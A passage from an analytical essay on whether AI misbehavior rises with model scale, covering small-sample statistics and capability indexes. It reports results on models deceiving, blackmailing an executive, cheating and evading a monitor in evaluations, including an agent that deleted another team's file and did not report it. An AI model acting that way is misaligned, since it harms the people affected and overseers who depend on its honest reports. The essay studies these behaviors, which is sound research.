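The two Claude models have different capability scores but nearly the same deception rates. In coding, they deceived about twice as often as the GPT models, even though Xu and colleagues found that the two families' coding scores were similar. GLM 5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on long workflows but deceived in 94% of them, compared with 48% for Sol.

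Capability also had no consistent effect across tasks. More capable models tended to deceive less in tool use and slightly more in coding. In long workflows, so many models were close to 100% that any trend would be hard to see. These patterns are suggestive at best, since they come from nine models on a chart.

The developer doesn't explain all the differences either. GPT-5.6 Sol deceived far less than Terra in long workflows, and DeepSeek V4 Pro deceived half as often as V4 Flash in coding. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller Anthropic model, deceived in 28% of coding tasks, less than half the rate of Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Xu and colleagues suggest that closely related models share training choices, while other models from the same company may differ in their data or objectives. This is plausible, but they had no access to the models' training.

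### When larger models behave better

A broader comparison provides evidence for both sides. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering honesty, manipulation, scheming and other behavior. An AI judge rated each response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

Mistral's three models took the last three places. Mistral Large 3, the company's largest model, scored 2.92, below Medium 3.1 (3.16) and Small 3.2 (3.05). OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B scored 3.82, well above Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 405B at 3.45. Petrova and Burden think closed models probably scored higher on average because the leading labs invested more in alignment training.

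Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, however, scores rose steadily with size:

| Qwen3 model | Average score | Scenarios passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14B | 3.31 | 52.7% |
| 32B | 3.32 | 53.1% |
| Next 80B | 3.45 | 56.9% |
| 235B | 3.77 | 65.6% |

There may be a scale trend within one developer's models, but here the larger models behave better. Good behavior also increased with capability across developers, with a correlation of 0.72 among the 19 models that have a score on Epoch AI's capability index. Capability therefore statistically accounts for about half of the variation in behavior (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

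That doesn't mean capability causes half of it, because the companies with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. Training could then be responsible for much of the correlation. The other half isn't necessarily due to training, since it also includes measurement error and all other differences between models.

### Two Google models

Two models from one company can differ as much as any two models from different companies. In Gray Swan's tracker, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has a cheating rate of 62.8%, while its Gemini 4 Neon has a rate of 8.0%.

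In one example of cheating from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran each variant of its scenarios five times. The uncertainty is considerable (the interval for Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% is 1.2% to 7.8%), but it is far too small to explain the gap between the two Google models.

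*Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash outperformed many large frontier models on a coding benchmark at far lower cost, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why it cheats. One possible explanation is reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching a desired result. If the automatic grader accepts a shortcut, the model learns to take it. Two models from one company could easily differ in how much of this training they received and how well the company guarded against shortcuts.

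No one outside Google can confirm that this happened. The models also differ in generation and product tier, and probably in size, so a supporter of the scale view could read the same numbers as evidence that larger models cheat less. The gap does show that misbehavior rates vary within a company. The other Gemini 4 models had rates of up to 19.5%, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5.

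The training view is hard to test because "training choices" can cover almost anything about a model except its size, and companies disclose little about them. A supporter can credit shared training when two models from one company behave alike, and say their training must have differed when they don't. Researchers can test the view only when they know what stayed the same, as with the two checkpoints of Opus 4.

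### Separate effects of training and scale

Even if training explains most of the differences between models, scale may still matter. In the scale-trend equation, training would set the intercept *a*, and scale would raise or lower the rate from that starting point. If the slope *b* were 0.7 for every training recipe, making Llama 3.1 70B ten times larger would raise its blackmail rate from 3% to about 6%, and making Ministral 8B ten times larger would raise its rate from 18% to about 31%. The 80-billion-parameter Ministral would still blackmail far more often than the 700-billion-parameter Llama. A chart of both companies' models could therefore show little or no relationship with size, even though a tenfold increase in size doubled the odds of blackmail at each company.

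The seven-model study fits this possibility well, because it found large differences between developers and small increases in misbehavior with size within Qwen and Llama. How misbehavior changes with size may also depend on the training recipe or the behavior being measured. For example, larger models might learn more from safety training, which would help explain why the larger Qwen3 models behaved better.

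The checkpoint comparison shows that training can change a model's rate of misbehavior while its size stays fixed. It can't settle whether training explains the differences between models, because it doesn't test the effect of changing size alone.

Very low rates can hide a scale trend too. A model that never blackmails in 100 runs could still have a true rate of around 3%. If safety training reduced a small model's rate to 0.5% and a larger model's to 2%, the larger one would be four times as likely to blackmail. But in 100 runs of each, the expected difference would be only one or two blackmail attempts, too small to distinguish from chance.

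## The view that a dozen models are too few to tell

A comparison of twelve models can easily miss a real scale trend, and it can also show one that arose by chance. Researchers who stress this problem take no side on whether capability or training explains misbehavior. They think most charts in the dispute include too few models to settle that question.

More testing of the same models doesn't help much. Running the blackmail test 1,000 times on each model instead of 100 gives a more precise rate for each, but there are still only twelve models to compare. The calculations below ignore the noise in each model's rate and treat the models as independent, although models from one developer tend to resemble each other. Both simplifications make small studies look more informative than they are.

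### The interval around a correlation

Suppose the correlation between capability and misbehavior across twelve models is 0.6. To find the 95% interval, statisticians usually start with the *Fisher transformation*. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the chance error around a high one is lopsided, with more room below than above. The transformation stretches the scale until the error is roughly symmetrical:

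z = ½ ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

Here r is the correlation and ln is the natural logarithm. On the new scale, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. A correlation of 0.6 becomes z = 0.693, and twelve models give a standard error of 1/√9, or 0.333. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 0.040 to 1.346. SAS's *The CORR Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, gives the formula for converting these limits back into correlations:

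r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1)

The result is an interval from 0.04 to 0.87. The true correlation could be close to zero, or misbehavior could follow capability very closely.

By the usual standard, a correlation is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong in less than 5% of studies. The minimum strength, whether the correlation is positive or negative, is 0.576 with twelve models, 0.666 with nine, and 0.374 with 28.

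The same arithmetic weakens claims that there is *no* trend. If twelve models show a correlation of exactly zero, the interval runs from −0.57 to 0.57. The simulated market with 12 frontier models found no correlation between capability and misaligned emails, but it therefore can't rule out a fairly strong one. For the seven open-weight models in the blackmail study, the correlation between size and blackmail was 0.26, with an even wider interval of about −0.61 to 0.85, so the low figure is hardly evidence that size doesn't matter.

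Some of the studies already described include enough models to pass this test. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of −0.599 between honesty and training compute across 27 models, with an interval of roughly −0.80 to −0.28. Petrova and Burden found a correlation of 0.72 between capability and good behavior across 19 models, with an interval of 0.39 to 0.88. Both intervals exclude zero, but models trained with more compute were less honest in the first study, while more capable models behaved better in the second. Neither result is likely to be due to chance, so the studies probably disagree because they used different behaviors, models and measures of scale.

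### How many models a study needs

The *power* of a study is the probability that it finds a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. For a correlation, the number of models this takes is about

n = ( (1.96 + 0.84) / z )² + 3

where z is the Fisher transformation of the true correlation, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. For a true correlation of 0.5, z is 0.549 and the study needs about 29 models. For 0.3, z is 0.310 and it needs about 85. The table also gives the outlook for a study that has only twelve:

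| True correlation | Chance of a significant result with 12 models | Average strength of the significant correlations | Models needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.65 | 783 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 0.67 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 0.70 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 74% | 0.75 | 13 |

A psychologist who needs 85 people can recruit them, but there may not be 85 suitable AI models. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked 28 models from seven providers to forecast events in simulated strategy games, and compared the quality of their forecasts with their scores on Epoch AI's capability index. On the longest-range forecasts, the more capable models did worse, with a correlation of −0.42. The team tried to add three weaker models to its experiments, but two of them gave usable forecasts too rarely to be included.

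Merrill and colleagues had about 9,240 scored answers at that range, but they based their interval on the 28 models. They drew 28 models at random from their list, allowing repeats, recalculated the correlation, and did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of these correlations ran from −0.72 to −0.02, close to the −0.69 to −0.06 that the Fisher formula gives. This method, called the bootstrap, doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve, which is useful for misbehavior rates because they often cluster near 0% or 100%.

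If a study covers every frontier model in existence, its correlation describes them exactly, apart from noise in the measured rates, so it's reasonable to ask what the "true" correlation would be. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines the true effect as the result of a hypothetical study with an infinitely large sample, and says that researchers should be able to imagine that sample. For a scale trend, it would consist of the models that developers could have built or might build next. This population is vague, but anyone who uses twelve existing models to predict the behavior of a larger one assumes one like it.

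### Why significant results from small studies are too large

The 15% in the table is a problem for researchers who find a significant correlation as well as for those who don't. With twelve models, a correlation has to reach 0.576 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.3, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by a factor of at least 1.9, and the average one by about 2.2.

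Gelman and Carlin call this factor the *exaggeration ratio*. For a normally distributed estimate, it is only 1.12 at 80% power, but it grows quickly once power falls below 50%. They also calculate how often a significant result has the wrong sign. With twelve models, this happens in about 1% of significant results if the true correlation is 0.3, and in about 20% if it is 0.1.

*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* describes it as a fallacy to conclude that an effect must be strong because even a small study detected it, since noise helps weak effects reach statistical significance. Readers are especially vulnerable to this error if researchers publish only their significant correlations.

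The calculation requires a rough estimate of the true effect's size. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents. Decades of research on births suggest that even a 1-point difference would be large. If the true difference were 1 point, a statistically significant result from that study would overstate it about eightfold on average. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) argues in reply that nobody can say a particular result is exaggerated without outside evidence of this kind.

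This objection matters for AI misbehavior because there is no long record of earlier measurements. If the true correlation is 0.8, a study of twelve models will find a significant result about 91% of the time, with hardly any exaggeration. But a reported 0.67 could be accurate or could be inflated from a true value of 0.3, and twelve models are too few to distinguish the two. The argument does rule out using the reported 0.67 to decide how many models the next study needs, because that study would include about 15 models, far too few if the true correlation is 0.3.

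### One extreme model

A single unusual model can create a trend. Suppose eleven models have an average capability score of 145, with a standard deviation of 5, and an average blackmail rate of 40%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and that the two are uncorrelated. A researcher then adds a small, older model that scores 125 and never blackmails. The correlation across all twelve rises from 0 to 0.59, which is statistically significant.

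The Spearman correlation, which uses only rank order, is much less sensitive to this. If the eleven models' ranks are also uncorrelated, adding a model that ranks last on both measures raises the correlation only to 0.23.

Researchers in machine translation have run into the same problem. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) examined how well automatic scores for translation systems agreed with human ratings. Most of its comparisons had 10 to 15 systems. One automatic score had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 without two outliers. For English–Russian, removing one system out of 12 changed the same score's correlation from −0.77 to 0.13. Another score agreed perfectly with human ratings for the four German–English systems ranked second to fifth, but was perfectly reversed for the four ranked first to fourth.

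Mathur and colleagues identify outliers by how far a system's human rating is from the median rating. They multiply the median of these distances by 1.483 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, and flag any system more than 2.5 of these units away. They don't apply the rule to automatic scores, because a system whose automatic score is badly wrong is real evidence about how well that score works. The equivalent for a scale trend would be to flag models with extreme capability scores and keep those with surprising misbehavior rates.

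Leaving the flagged model out isn't always right either. A weak model that never blackmails may be evidence that blackmail takes some capability, as we would expect from the notice-plan-execute argument. But it isn't evidence about whether misbehavior rises among the other eleven models, even though a correlation of 0.59 would suggest that it does. Reporting the correlation with and without the extreme model shows the difference that model makes.

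### Choosing what to plot

A researcher who wants to chart misbehavior against scale has many options. There might be four stand-ins for scale, such as estimated parameters, estimated compute, a benchmark index and release date, and five kinds of misbehavior. That makes 20 possible charts. If there is no real trend in any of them and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is

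1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice, the charts' results would be correlated, because they use the same models and related stand-ins for scale. This makes the chance of at least one false positive lower than 64%, but the expected number of false positives is still one in 20 tests. Repeating the analysis on only reasoning models, or only models released this year, adds more charts. Even an honest researcher can easily try several reasonable analyses and write about the one that seems clearest.

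Xu and colleagues' study of deception in nine models shows some of the choices an analyst has. They measured capability with a different benchmark for each kind of task. Choosing between neutral tasks and versions with an inducement to deceive can also change how the models rank. With ordinary instructions, Grok 4.5 deceived in 3% of long workflows, the second-lowest rate of the nine. With the inducement, it deceived in almost 100%, the highest rate.

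Even the choice of scoring rule can change the direction of a trend. Merrill and colleagues scored one set of forecasts in two standard ways. The correlation with capability was −0.51 when the score reflected how far the whole predicted range was from the outcome, and +0.50 when it reflected only whether the model correctly judged that a quantity would pass a certain threshold. Both correlations were significant, so a researcher who used only one rule would have reported a clear trend with no reason to suspect that the other rule gave the opposite result.

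The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence for each difference when there are more comparisons. *MemRiskBench* (2026) compared five small models on five risks, such as leaking information from one context into another, for a total of 50 pairwise comparisons. In the clearest, one model passed 1 of 24 leakage tests and another passed 10. The probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large (the p-value) was 0.004. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, which raised it to 0.22 and left none of the 50 differences significant.

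Correcting for multiple tests makes a real correlation much harder to detect in a small study. With twelve models, a simple correction for 20 tests would raise the correlation needed for significance from 0.576 to nearly 0.8. A true correlation of 0.7 would then reach significance about 28% of the time instead of 74%. Researchers can avoid much of this loss by choosing one behavior and one measure of scale before looking at the results, and labeling everything else as exploratory.

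### Thirteen models and a correlation of 0.84

One recent study has an unusually strong correlation for its size. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, wanted to predict which models would pursue harmful goals while escaping detection. They gave 13 models 29 relatively short tests and combined the results into a loss-of-control score:

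score = motive × capability × evasion

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Motive covers tendencies such as self-preservation and power-seeking. Capability covers skills that could enable serious harm, including hacking and long software tasks. Evasion covers deception, sabotage and other ways of defeating a monitor. A model with factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 would score 0.14. The actual scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17.

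The team then ran the models through 400 longer simulations, with 20 variations on each of 20 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent short of memory can kill another program and pass this off as routine optimization. A run counted as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, didn't catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84.

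The Fisher transformation turns the correlation of 0.84 into 1.221, and with 13 models the standard error is 1/√10, or 0.316. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation is therefore about 0.54 to 0.95. This is clearly above zero, so 13 models were enough to show that the score has some predictive value, but not how much. Squaring the two limits shows that the score could account for anywhere from 29% to 90% of the variation in failure rates.

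Huang and colleagues also report a correlation within each of four risk domains, ranging from 0.51 to 0.64. Each correlation is based on 65 points, one for each of the 13 models in each of the domain's five scenarios. If these points were independent, the interval around the lowest correlation would be 0.30 to 0.67. But a generally cautious model will tend to have a low failure rate in all five scenarios, so its five points partly repeat the same information. The 13 points for one scenario are also related, because some scenarios are harder than others.

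Entering each of 13 points five times would not change the correlation, but the formula would count the copies as new evidence and shrink the interval on the z scale by about 60%. With 13 independent points, the interval around 0.51 would be −0.06 to 0.83. The real uncertainty probably lies between these two calculations, because the score varies across the five scenarios. An analysis that resampled whole models and whole scenarios would estimate it better.

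None of these correlations measures a scale trend. Capability is only one of the score's three factors, and the other two include direct measurements of misbehavior. The 0.84 correlation therefore mostly means that models that do badly on short tests of motive, capability and evasion also do badly in long simulations that combine all three. Huang and colleagues conclude that capability alone doesn't explain the differences. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often. Further training also reduced Qwen3.5-27B's failure rate from 32% to 25% without changing its size.

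Plotting the failure rates against size instead would leave only ten models, because the study's list gives no size for GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Five of the ten are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, and the correlation needed for significance would rise to 0.632. Even among these ten, "size" is ambiguous. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, while the nominally smaller Qwen3.5-27B uses all 27 billion.

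Qwen3-14B may also be an extreme point. Huang and colleagues deliberately included this older, smaller model as a baseline below the frontier, and it was much worse than the others at autonomous tasks and hacking. Its overall risk score was close to that of MiniMax-M2.5, a far larger model, so it isn't isolated in the data behind the 0.84 correlation. It would have much more influence on the trend in a chart of misbehavior against size or capability.

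### What a few models can establish

Defenders of small comparisons can reply that a large enough difference can be shown with only a few models. *CAREBench* (2026) tested seven frontier models on child-safety risks, and their failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4. The gap is far larger than the variation between repeated runs. A parent could choose between those two models on this basis without seeing results for a dozen others. But that comparison concerns only two models, and the gap could come from anything that differs between them, including their training.

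A very consistent trend can also show up in a few models. Suppose that among five models, each larger one misbehaves more. A random order would be perfect in either direction 2 times in 120, or 1.7% of the time. But swapping two neighbors in the order raises the probability of a result at least that strong to 8.3%. Among the five Anthropic models in Merrill and colleagues' study, the correlation between capability and forecast quality was −0.82, and random pairing would produce one at least as strong 13% of the time.

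Another reply is that several weak results can add up. A correlation of 0.4 across twelve models isn't significant, since its interval runs from −0.23 to 0.79. If four studies each found 0.4 in a different set of twelve models, the combined interval would be 0.10 to 0.64. According to SAS, Fisher proposed combining correlations this way as one use of his transformation, but it applies to different samples. Four behaviors measured in the same twelve models provide less evidence, because anything unusual about one model can affect all four results.

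Merrill and colleagues faced this problem with their six types of forecasting question. More capable models did worse on the four types where the researchers expected them to and better on the other two. If each direction were an independent coin toss, the chance of this exact pattern would be 1 in 64. They warn that the real chance is higher, because all six types concern the same simulated worlds.

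Still, agreement across very different behaviors is some evidence, because a model that does badly on one test can do well on another. GPT-5.4 had the highest failure rate in *CAREBench* but blackmailed the executive in only 1% of runs. If misbehavior rose with capability in tests as different as these, a peculiarity of one test would be an unlikely explanation, though an unusual selection of models could still be responsible.

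Showing that a model misbehaves doesn't require a trend. GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 91 of 100 runs, which puts its rate in that test between about 84% and 95%, and OpenAI could act on this result without knowing whether larger models are worse. A trend matters for decisions about models that don't exist yet, and developers can't always wait for 85 models before deciding. An interval of 0.04 to 0.87 is a poor basis for predicting how the next model will behave, but it is still a reason to test that model more carefully.

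## Whether a capability score can stand in for size or compute

Most studies that compare closed models can't plot misbehavior against size, so they plot it against a capability score instead. Mazeika and colleagues used scores on the MMLU exam. Petrova and Burden used Epoch AI's capability index, as did Merrill and colleagues. But capability doesn't rise with size and compute in the same way at every company, so a trend against capability can't be treated as a trend against size or compute.

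### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number per model, as Epoch AI's *Overview* explains. Most models have results on only some of these benchmarks, so Epoch AI uses *item response theory*, a method exam boards use to compare students who sit different exams. When several models have taken the same two benchmarks, their scores show which is harder, and a chain of such overlaps puts every model and benchmark on one scale.

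Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Performance is the score, from 0 to 1, that model m should get on benchmark b. C_m is the model's capability (its ECI). D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is its slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The logistic function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

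The benchmark WeirdML, for example, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.368, and σ(0.368) is 0.59, so the model should score 59%. ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so the same model should score 72% on it. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

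Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the observed scores. Because the scale is arbitrary, Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The fit uses no information about compute, release date or developer, so guesses about hidden compute don't affect the index, but the fit also does not establish how much compute a given ECI score corresponds to.

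These are some of the scores that Epoch AI had on September 1, 2026:

| Model | Developer | ECI | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 157.3 | 154.7 to 159.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 157.1 | 155.2 to 159.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 156.2 | 154.5 to 158.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (August version) | DeepSeek | 155.2 | 153.5 to 157.2 |

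Newer models have since passed them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. It puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, about a point higher than in September. Small shifts like this are normal because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results.

### Capability and compute within a model family

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, worked out how a score of this kind relates to compute. They collected benchmark results for 77 pretrained models from 21 families. (A family is in effect a size ladder, such as Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.) A single weighted average of the benchmarks captured nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within a family, this average rose in almost a straight line with the logarithm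 of training compute, with an R² above 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect line:

S = θ_f × log₁₀(compute) + ν_f

S is capability and f is the model family. The slope θ_f is how much capability the family gains from a tenfold increase in compute, and ν_f sets its starting level. Both vary by family because developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. Ruan and colleagues proposed S as a surrogate for scale, even for models like GPT-4, whose compute is secret.

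On Epoch AI's capability scale, Llama 2 gained 15 points between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 gained 10 points between 8 and 70 billion, then only 3.5 between 70 and 405 billion. The uncertainty intervals for these older models are many points wide, so the differences in how fast scores rose with size are uncertain. If the models in each series trained on the same amount of text, compute grew in proportion to size, and ten points per tenfold increase in compute is a reasonable rough estimate.

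Now suppose that families f and g have the same slope θ and that each has a model with the same capability. Setting the two equations equal gives

log₁₀(compute_g / compute_f) = (ν_f − ν_g) / θ

With a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, a family that starts 10 points lower needs ten times the compute to reach the same score. Differences this large occur, at least in size. Falcon-180B and Mistral 7B came out three weeks apart in September 2023, and both have an ECI of about 112, although Falcon has about 25 times as many parameters.

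Replacing compute with a capability score can also reverse a trend's sign. Suppose misbehavior depends only on compute, and each tenfold increase adds 0.7 to the log-odds. Company A trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP that misbehaves in 20% of runs. Company B uses 10²⁶ FLOP, so its model misbehaves in 33%. Suppose also that tenfold more compute adds 10 points to the capability score, but A's models score 20 points higher than B's at equal compute. A's model then scores 10 points above B's, so across the two models misbehavior rises with compute but falls with capability score.

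Ruan and colleagues also assumed that performance on a complex task depends on S in the same way for every model family. This worked well for abilities, and they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. But the assumption fails for blackmail, and a capability score generally predicts what a model can do much better than what it will do. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have nearly equal ECIs (155.0 and 154.6), yet in the 22-model study Opus never blackmailed the executive and Gemini did so in 95% of runs.

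### Efficient recipes and large models

Two later works changed how researchers separate capability from scale. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, objected that the 2024 method estimates a separate scaling coefficient for every pairing of family and benchmark, which makes it hard to interpret and poor at prediction. They replaced it with

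ability = α_l + βᵀx

where α_l is an effect shared by every model in family l, x holds the model's size and number of training tokens, and β is the same for all families. Ability here is a set of separate skills, such as mathematics and instruction following. They fitted the equation to hundreds of open models on 12 benchmarks, and found that patterns specific to each skill described the data better than one overall law. So the compute behind an index score also depends on which skills the index happens to weight.

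In this equation, x is known for an open model, so the researcher can subtract its contribution and learn how efficient the model family is. For a closed model with nothing disclosed, the researcher can infer only the sum from benchmark scores, so a high score could come from an efficient recipe or from a very large model.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in some analyses of benchmark scores appeared to be little more than a stand-in for parameter count. In those analyses, social scientists had applied the statistical tools they use for human intelligence and ignored model size. This result is more encouraging for users of the proxy, although Kearns treated it as a defect. Kearns also saw this problem in the 2024 method, and built a model in which size influences capabilities, which in turn produce benchmark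 scores with some measurement error. This model removed the dominant factor and was better at predicting results on benchmarks it hadn't seen.

If general capability mostly reflects size, a capability score is a good proxy for size. But Kearns used open models from a public leaderboard, and post-training can now raise a score without adding parameters. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of its 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The Instruct version has an ECI of 139.0, and the Thinking version, which reasons at length before answering, has 144.8. That gap is larger than the one between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 405B.

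### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Among closed models, the proxy fails most clearly for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, released in February and August 2025. GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Yet GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, 12.4 points above GPT-4.5's 137.6. At ten points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap would correspond to about 17 times as much compute for GPT-5.

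The explanation is post-training. Until recently, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to train models to reason that made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI estimates, from limited data, that these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI seems to have applied the new methods to a model smaller than GPT-4.5 because using them at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken too much time and too many experiments.

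This is an outside estimate, and it counts only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 in total, once its experiments are included. It's also unclear what to count when a large model writes training data for a smaller one. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to return to larger training runs, so the reversal may have been temporary.

In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. One of them, o3, scores 21 points above GPT-4. If scores rose ten points per tenfold increase in compute, the gain would have been less than 5 points.

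The cause of GPT-5's high score is a bigger problem for a misbehavior chart than the error in its position. Reasoning training, a form of post-training, raises capability scores and may also change a model's propensity to misbehave, given Apollo Research's finding about reinforcement learning and reward-seeking. If a researcher plots misbehavior against ECI, the axis meant to represent scale therefore partly reflects post-training, which is another possible explanation for the misbehavior.

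### The component that separates Claude

Developers also affect benchmark scores in another way. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a principal component analysis of the data behind the ECI. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half the variation, so it appears to measure general capability.

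The second component gave positive weights to tests of agents, such as The Agent Company and OSWorld, and negative weights to tests of vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the analyst immediately recognized it as "Claude." The five highest-scoring models on it were all Claude models, from Sonnet 3.5 to Opus 4, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, with GPT-5 last.

This component is statistically borderline, barely larger than the components Epoch AI found in random data of the same shape. The analysis also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. These may often have come from the same company, which could exaggerate that company's profile. However, the weights fit Anthropic's known focus on agentic coding, and later results show a similar split. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics, but 164 on the software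 engineering version, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall on GDPx, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, but was weak at software engineering.

A signature like this matters because developers also differ in how much their models misbehave, so the choice of benchmarks can create or remove a trend. Suppose GPT-6 Astra cheats less than Claude Fable 5.1, just as GPT-6.2 Astra cheats less than Fable 5.2 in Gray Swan's tracker. Cheating would then fall with capability on the general index but rise with it on the software engineering index, because the indexes rank the two models in opposite order.

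A developer's safety policy can also change the score directly. Claude Fable 5 launched with safeguards that block some requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when the model refused a task, evaluators could count it as a failure or send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, recorded this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index. A cautious developer's model could therefore look less capable than it is, or its score could partly reflect the older model's performance.

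Epoch AI mentions a bias in the other direction for open-weight models, whose developers may train more aggressively for benchmarks. Most models with public sizes are open-weight. If their scores are inflated, any conversion from capability to size that researchers derive from them will be inaccurate for closed models.

### Other proxies

Some researchers use a simpler stand-in than a 41-benchmark index.

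| Proxy | Why researchers use it | What can change it besides scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single benchmark | Cheap and easy to repeat | Training aimed at the test; saturation |
| Release date | Public for every model | Every improvement in training methods |
| Price | Public, and large models cost more to run | Profit margins, hardware, competition |
| Task time horizon | Close to the work that agents do | Training on agentic tasks |

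Scores on one benchmark correlate fairly well with scores on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks and 0.90 between individual benchmarks and the ECI. The second figure overstates the agreement because the ECI is calculated from those same benchmarks, and the lowest correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was only 0.46. Epoch AI also warns that comparing models from very different years inflates such correlations, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one.

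The larger problem is that a benchmark can only separate models within a limited range of capability. Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score near the top. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a trade-off in benchmark design: a benchmark whose questions are about equally hard is precise over a narrow range of capability, while one whose questions vary widely in difficulty covers more models but measures each less precisely.

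Tests of factual knowledge may track a model's size better than a broad capability index does. Artificial Analysis (2026) generally sees a strong relationship between open-weight models' size and their accuracy on its test, and it took Claude Fable 5's high score as a sign that the model could be larger than Anthropic's earlier public models.

Release date is the weakest of the four as a measure of scale. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day, with scores of 150, 145.9 and 141.1. The amount of progress in a year also varies. The best score rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning training and by 14 for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024. Release date also correlates with everything else that changed over time, including safety training.

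Price has one advantage as a proxy for size, because the cost of running a model depends partly on its size. But the developer sets the price and can change it at any time. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra costs 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol ($10 instead of $4 per million input tokens) while performing about the same on Artificial Analysis's general index. Astra may be a much larger model, or OpenAI may simply be charging more for it.

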